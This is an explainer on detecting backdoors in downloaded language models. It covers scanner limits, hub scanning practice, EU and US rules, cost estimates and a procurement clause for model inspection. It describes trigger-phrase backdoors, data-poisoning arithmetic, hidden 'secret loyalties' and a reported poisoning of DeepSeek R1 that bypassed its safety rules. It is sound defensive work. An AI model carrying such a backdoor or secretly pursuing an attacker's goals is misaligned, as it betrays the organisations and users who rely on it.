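"This model contains no backdoor" is a claim that no inspector can support. A defensible statement names the file, the tests, their measured error rates and the kinds of backdoor they covered. For the contractor's customer-service model, with invented results, it might read:

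> On 3 December 2026 we scanned the model file with the SHA-256 hash below, using the model's own chat template, and the scan raised no alarm. In our trial on the same base model with the same compression, the scanner caught 17 of 20 planted backdoors and flagged none of 50 clean models. The planted backdoors were triggered by fixed phrases and produced either a fixed reply or insecure code. We did not test for triggers defined by meaning or spread over a conversation, for harmful behaviour without a trigger, or for backdoors designed to evade this scanner. This result applies only to the file with this hash.

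The trial figures should appear as counts, because "85% detection" doesn't show how small the trial was. With 17 of 20 caught, the true detection rate for such backdoors could be between about 62% and 97%. If a manager wants a one-line summary, "we found no backdoor of the kinds we tested for" is accurate.

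## Who should inspect, and what rules ask for

A hub could inspect models when people upload them, an organisation could inspect the ones it downloads, or either could hire an independent laboratory. Most of the responsibility for running scans, paying for them and answering for mistakes currently falls to the organisation, because hubs mainly look for malicious code and official texts contain little guidance on how to search a model's weights.

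### What hubs scan for today

Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* lists a scan for passwords and access keys alongside the malware and pickle scans. Outside scanners cover more file types. Hugging Face says that Protect AI's tool also catches attacks in files from Keras, another model-building library, and JFrog lists nine file types its scanner can read, including GGUF. Hugging Face warns on an older page that the antivirus program ClamAV misses pickle attacks, but Cisco has since added a check to ClamAV that finds unsafe code in common model files within milliseconds.

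All these scans look for code or leaked secrets, and none tests what a model has learned. Khilar's model with the "Quartz ledger:" trigger would get the same "ok" badge as a clean one. Hugging Face also says that its pickle scan is not foolproof and that users are responsible for checking whether a file is safe.

Microsoft runs four checks on the most visible models in its Foundry catalogue before release. The one it calls backdoor detection looks for signs that a model can run arbitrary code or make network calls, rather than for hidden triggers. Another check examines the model's layers and matrices for tampering or corruption. This is closer to a weight inspection, but if the original publisher trained the backdoor in, the file is neither corrupt nor altered. For DeepSeek R1, Microsoft also had experts read the source code and red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses)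 probe the model.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which announced the scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues, treats scanning for malware and searching for poisoned weights as separate tasks. It recommends the scanner as one part of a broader defence.

A buyer who reads only a scanned model's card could easily conclude that somebody had ruled out a trained-in backdoor. According to HiddenLayer, whose scanner Microsoft uses, the card of each scanned model carries verification that it is "free from vulnerabilities, malicious code, and tampering". But Microsoft says that no scan can detect all malicious action.

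### Hub, organisation or laboratory

| | Hub, at upload | Organisation, at download | Independent laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference models | Thousands of relatives of popular models, though nobody has shown that they are clean | Few, unless it trains its own | Can train its own and keep them secret |
| Cost | One scan serves every downloader | Repeats scans that others have already run | High for each model |
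| Incentive | Wants many uploads and few disputes with publishers | Suffers the harm, so has good reason to look | Depends on who pays |
| Liability | Tells users to check for themselves | Answers to its own customers and regulators | Mostly what its contract promises |
| Risk that people misread a badge | High, because strangers see it without the details | Low, because its own staff ran the tests | High if the certificate omits the error rates |

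A hub could afford the machines to run BAIT on 2,500 new models a day. It would need 23, which would cost about $1,100 a day at an assumed price of $2 an hour each. But with a false positive rate of 1%, the hub would have to investigate about 25 false alarms a day. If each took one person a working day at $400, the investigations would cost $10,000 a day, nine times as much as the scans.

If organisations do the scanning themselves, they duplicate a lot of work. 1,000 companies scanning the same popular model would use about 220 machine-hours, while a hub could scan it once in 13 minutes. The companies can't rely on the hub's scan alone, though, because many will compress the model, merge it or train it further before using it, and only they have the final file.

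Responsibility for a backdoor is also hard to assign. Casper and colleagues note that accountability is harder to determine when many parties, often in several countries, have handled an open-weight model. The Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (2026) at Oxford found the same difficulty with AI components that an organisation uses but doesn't control. Many open models come with a licence such as Apache 2.0, which disclaims warranties, so a downloader may have nobody to claim against.

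A model's publisher may not know that it contains a hidden trigger. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) report in *AI Integrity* that a security researcher called Pliny the Liberator put text into public code repositories that later became training data for DeepSeek R1, and that users could then bypass the model's safety rules. If that account is right, the person who planted the behaviour had no connection with the company that released the model.

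If publishers pay an independent laboratory for certificates, the laboratory has a reason to be lenient, because they can take their business elsewhere. It could avoid much of this pressure by testing scanners instead of models, as NIST did for TrojAI, using models that the teams building the scanners had never seen. Testing 20 scanners twice a year would take 40 evaluations, while testing every new model on Hugging Face would take more than 900,000.

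This suggests a sensible division of work in which the hub runs tests that need little compute and publishes the scores, a laboratory measures how often those tests are wrong, and the organisation inspects the file it plans to deploy.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act comes closest to making inspection a legal duty. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems need cybersecurity that suits their risks. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or judges whether people can repay a loan. Where appropriate, this cybersecurity must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning.

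The article describes model poisoning as an attempt to manipulate "pre-trained components used in training", which covers a company that downloads a backdoored base model and fine-tunes it. The description fits less well if the company runs the model unchanged, since no training takes place, but the article also covers "model flaws" and attempts by outsiders to alter a system's outputs. Because it specifies no test or acceptable error rate, a company and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether a signature check and a behavioural scan are enough.

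These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that a stand-alone system already on the market by the 2027 date must comply only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards. A hiring tool released in November 2027 containing an uninspected model could therefore remain exempt for years. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

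Orrick says that the same amendments will give simpler documentation and tailored limits on fines to companies with fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. The Commission must also ask for technical standards that cover the AI Act and existing product law together, and these could eventually specify a backdoor test.

Many downloads will never come under Article 15. The contractor's customer-service model, for example, would probably not count as high-risk.

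### What American and allied agencies advise

The most detailed official advice comes from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), which updated it in March 2026. Agencies from seven other countries, including the US National Security Agency, joined the Centre in issuing it. The guidance describes backdoor poisoning and tells buyers to ask how a supplier knows that nobody has maliciously modified its model. It advises organisations to write security requirements into contracts, ask for a bill of materials and keep a register of the model versions they have tested and approved. It warns that a hash cannot reveal changes made before publication.

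The Australian Cyber Security Centre's advice on testing is weaker. It says unexpected results in performance tests can be a sign of poisoning. That may be true of an attack that makes the whole model worse, but an organisation that followed only this advice would approve every model that Khilar and Mada built.

American guidance deals mostly with general security and record-keeping. *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, announced advice for organisations that run AI systems built by others. In May 2026, CISA and its G7 partners published a list of what a bill of materials for AI should contain. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) says this extends the usual list of software components to models, datasets and performance indicators.

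CISA published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) in July 2026, with support from agencies in many countries. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) reports that the new elements include each component's hash and the algorithm that produced it. These records would help a buyer show which file an inspector had examined.

NIST has been preparing a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. The roadmap in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026) still listed further drafts before the final text in May 2026.

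US state laws on frontier AI do not generally reach an organisation that merely downloads a model. California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Even fine-tuning a downloaded model normally falls far short of this. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per weight per token, so training an 8-billion-weight model on 10 million tokens takes about

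6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations,

roughly 200 million times below the threshold.

Officials have examined foreign open-weight models partly for political bias. When discussing tests for such bias, Banerjee and Aarne cite an evaluation of DeepSeek's models by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They also cite a White House order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, when they call for purchasing rules that require ideological neutrality. Asking a model many questions about sensitive subjects can expose a consistent bias, but it is no better than a benchmark at finding a hidden trigger.

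### Red teams, certifiers and voluntary standards

Reese and colleagues recommend that a dedicated AI red team or a certification body test models before organisations use them in critical systems. They argue that no single organisation can fully vet all the outside data and models it depends on. This supports a shared certifier more than a red team in every company, since most companies would struggle to train reference models and keep up with new attacks. Reese and colleagues also want organisations to check provenance, filter inputs and monitor the model in use.

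Banerjee and Aarne worry about secret loyalties as well as ordinary backdoors. A model with a secret loyalty pursues an attacker's goals in many situations without needing a trigger. They judged that models still lacked the abilities this requires but might gain them in the near future. A search for triggers would not find such a model, which is one reason they also want developers to audit training data and organisations to restrict what models can do.

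They explain why filtering the training data is not enough with a calculation based on the study by Souly and colleagues. The 250 poisoned documents in that study averaged about 1,150 tokens each, or 287,500 tokens in all. If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker has to supply 1,000 times as much:

287,500 / 0.001 ≈ 288 million tokens.

That is still only 0.00029% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens, but it would mean planting 250,000 documents instead of 250, so the filter makes the attack considerably harder.

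Banerjee and Aarne propose four actions for the US government:

- Intelligence agencies would test the security of leading AI companies, while private specialists tried to poison copies of their training systems.
- NIST would write voluntary standards for protecting models against tampering.
- A new centre would let AI companies and security agencies share information about attacks.
- Government research agencies would hire three programme managers, one of whom would continue TrojAI's work on detection.

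The tests would begin with one or two volunteers and could become compulsory by the third year for leading developers with large federal contracts. Banerjee and Aarne prefer voluntary standards to compulsory audits because standards would let companies choose protection that suits their risks and give government buyers a benchmark to measure companies against. Those buyers have some influence, as the potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023.

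The proposals would do little directly to help someone choosing a fine-tune on Hugging Face. Banerjee and Aarne limit them to the most advanced models, to spare smaller developers the cost. They would not cover an 8-billion-weight model from an unknown uploader, though better detectors from the research programme could still help.

Their standards borrow a scale from RAND, a US research institute. The lowest of their three levels should withstand about ten experienced attackers with up to $1 million, and the highest about 1,000 people with close to $1 billion. RAND designed its scale to measure protection against theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends it from stolen weights to stolen research ideas, and adds supplier checks starting at the third of five levels. A high rating would suggest that outsiders could not easily have tampered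 with a model before release, but it would not show what the developer had trained into the model or what a later fine-tuner had added.

### Should scanning be compulsory?

The main objection to compulsory scanning is that the tests are not ready. TrojAI's language-model detectors, for example, performed poorly on less reliable backdoors. Supporters can point to malware scanners, which hubs rightly run even though they miss some attacks. That comparison justifies running backdoor scans and studying the results, but not blocking an upload because of one score, since malware scanners are built from a large record of real attacks and backdoor detectors mostly from examples that researchers made.

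Small publishers would also suffer from false alarms. At a false positive rate of 1%, somebody who uploads 20 clean models has an 18% chance of at least one flag. Clearing that flag could mean training another model on checked data, which a hobbyist may be unable to afford. Even file scanners, which look for something much better defined, raise false alarms. JFrog, which has a commercial interest in the claim, says the scanners on Hugging Face produced many of them before JFrog added its own scanner.

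A hub could spare most small publishers by scanning only popular models. Running BAIT once on the 44,000 or so models that account for nearly all downloads would take 9,700 machine-hours, or about $19,000 at $2 an hour. However, an attacker targeting a particular industry may publish a specialised model that only a few companies download, which this policy would miss. A better way to protect small publishers would be for the hub to pay for scans and keep unconfirmed flags private.

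The most serious objection to scanning is that false assurance could leave users worse off than no scan at all. Suppose a company's own review of a model's output catches 90% of payloads. Adding a scan that catches 88% of backdoored models would cut the share missed from 10% to 1.2%, if the two fail independently. If the company drops its review because of a "scanned" badge, the share rises to 12%. A hub could reduce this risk by replacing the badge with a short list of the tests, their error counts and the kinds of backdoor they don't cover, though some users would still see only that the model had passed.

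For now, requiring disclosure would make more sense than requiring scanning. Hubs and suppliers would have to state which tests they had run and how those tests had performed, or that they had run none. This would let buyers compare suppliers without forcing anyone to rely on a weak detector. Organisations that use models where a payload could do serious damage should also require an inspection in their contracts.

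### A model procurement clause

The following clause is a starting point, and a lawyer should adapt it to local law.

> 1. The Supplier shall deliver the files listed in Annex A, with a SHA-256 hash for each. The list shall include the weights, any adapter, the tokenizer, the chat template and the settings, and shall name the exact version of the base model.
> 2. The Supplier shall inspect these exact files for hidden triggers with the tools and settings in Annex B, and shall give the Customer every score, including those below the alarm threshold.
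> 3. The Supplier shall identify the clean and backdoored models it used to set each threshold, and who trained them.
> 4. For each tool, the Supplier shall report how many backdoored models it caught and how many clean models it flagged, in a trial on at least 20 backdoored and 60 clean models that were not used to set the threshold. These models shall have the same base model and compression as the delivered files.
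> 5. The Supplier shall inspect the files no more than 90 days before delivery, and shall state the date of the inspection and the version of each tool.
> 6. The Supplier shall repeat the inspection every 12 months, and also if any file changes, if anyone credibly reports poisoning in the base model or training data, if new evidence shows that a tool's error rates were wrong, or if the Customer gives the model access to more sensitive systems.
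> 7. If an inspection raises an alarm, the Customer may reject the files and receive a replacement or refund without proving that a backdoor exists. An inspection without an alarm does not guarantee that the model has no backdoor.

The hashes prevent the supplier from inspecting one version and delivering another. They need to cover the chat template as well as the weights, since the attacker changed the template in the Mir2k models. The name of the base model lets the customer compute ΔW and check the supplier's work.

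The clause calls for named tools and all their scores because "we scanned the model" could refer to a virus check, and a score just below the threshold may be worth a second look. Since the supplier has an interest in passing its own model, the customer should rerun at least one test or name an independent laboratory in Annex B.

The reference set shows whether the threshold suits the model. If the supplier calibrated the detector on adapters of a different rank, the customer can see the mismatch and ask for a new calibration. It also matters who trained the reference models, because models from a public hub may contain backdoors themselves.

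The trial sizes are a compromise between cost and certainty. If a tool flags none of 60 clean models, its false positive rate is probably below 5%. If it catches all 20 backdoored ones, its detection rate for those kinds of backdoor is probably above 86%. For adapters that each take an hour to train and 13 minutes to scan, the trial needs about 98 machine-hours, or roughly $200 plus the designers' time. Annex B should describe the planted triggers and payloads, because a trial that used only rare words as triggers would give little evidence of how well the tool detects triggers defined by subject matter.

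The date matters because detectors and attacks both change. The 90-day and 12-month periods are matters of judgement, and a customer could shorten them for a model that writes production code. Most events that require a new inspection change the file or the evidence about it. Wider access requires one because it increases the damage a missed backdoor could do, so the customer may want a more thorough test than it accepted at first.

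The last item means the customer doesn't have to prove sabotage, which may be impossible without the trigger. It is also fair to an honest supplier, who loses a sale after a false alarm but isn't accused of sabotage. Suppliers will charge for that risk based on how often inspection tools flag clean models.

A free download from a hub usually has no supplier to sign the clause. The organisation can still use the first six items as its own acceptance form. Its security team would fill in the hashes, tests and error counts, and its deployment system would load only files whose hashes are on the form.
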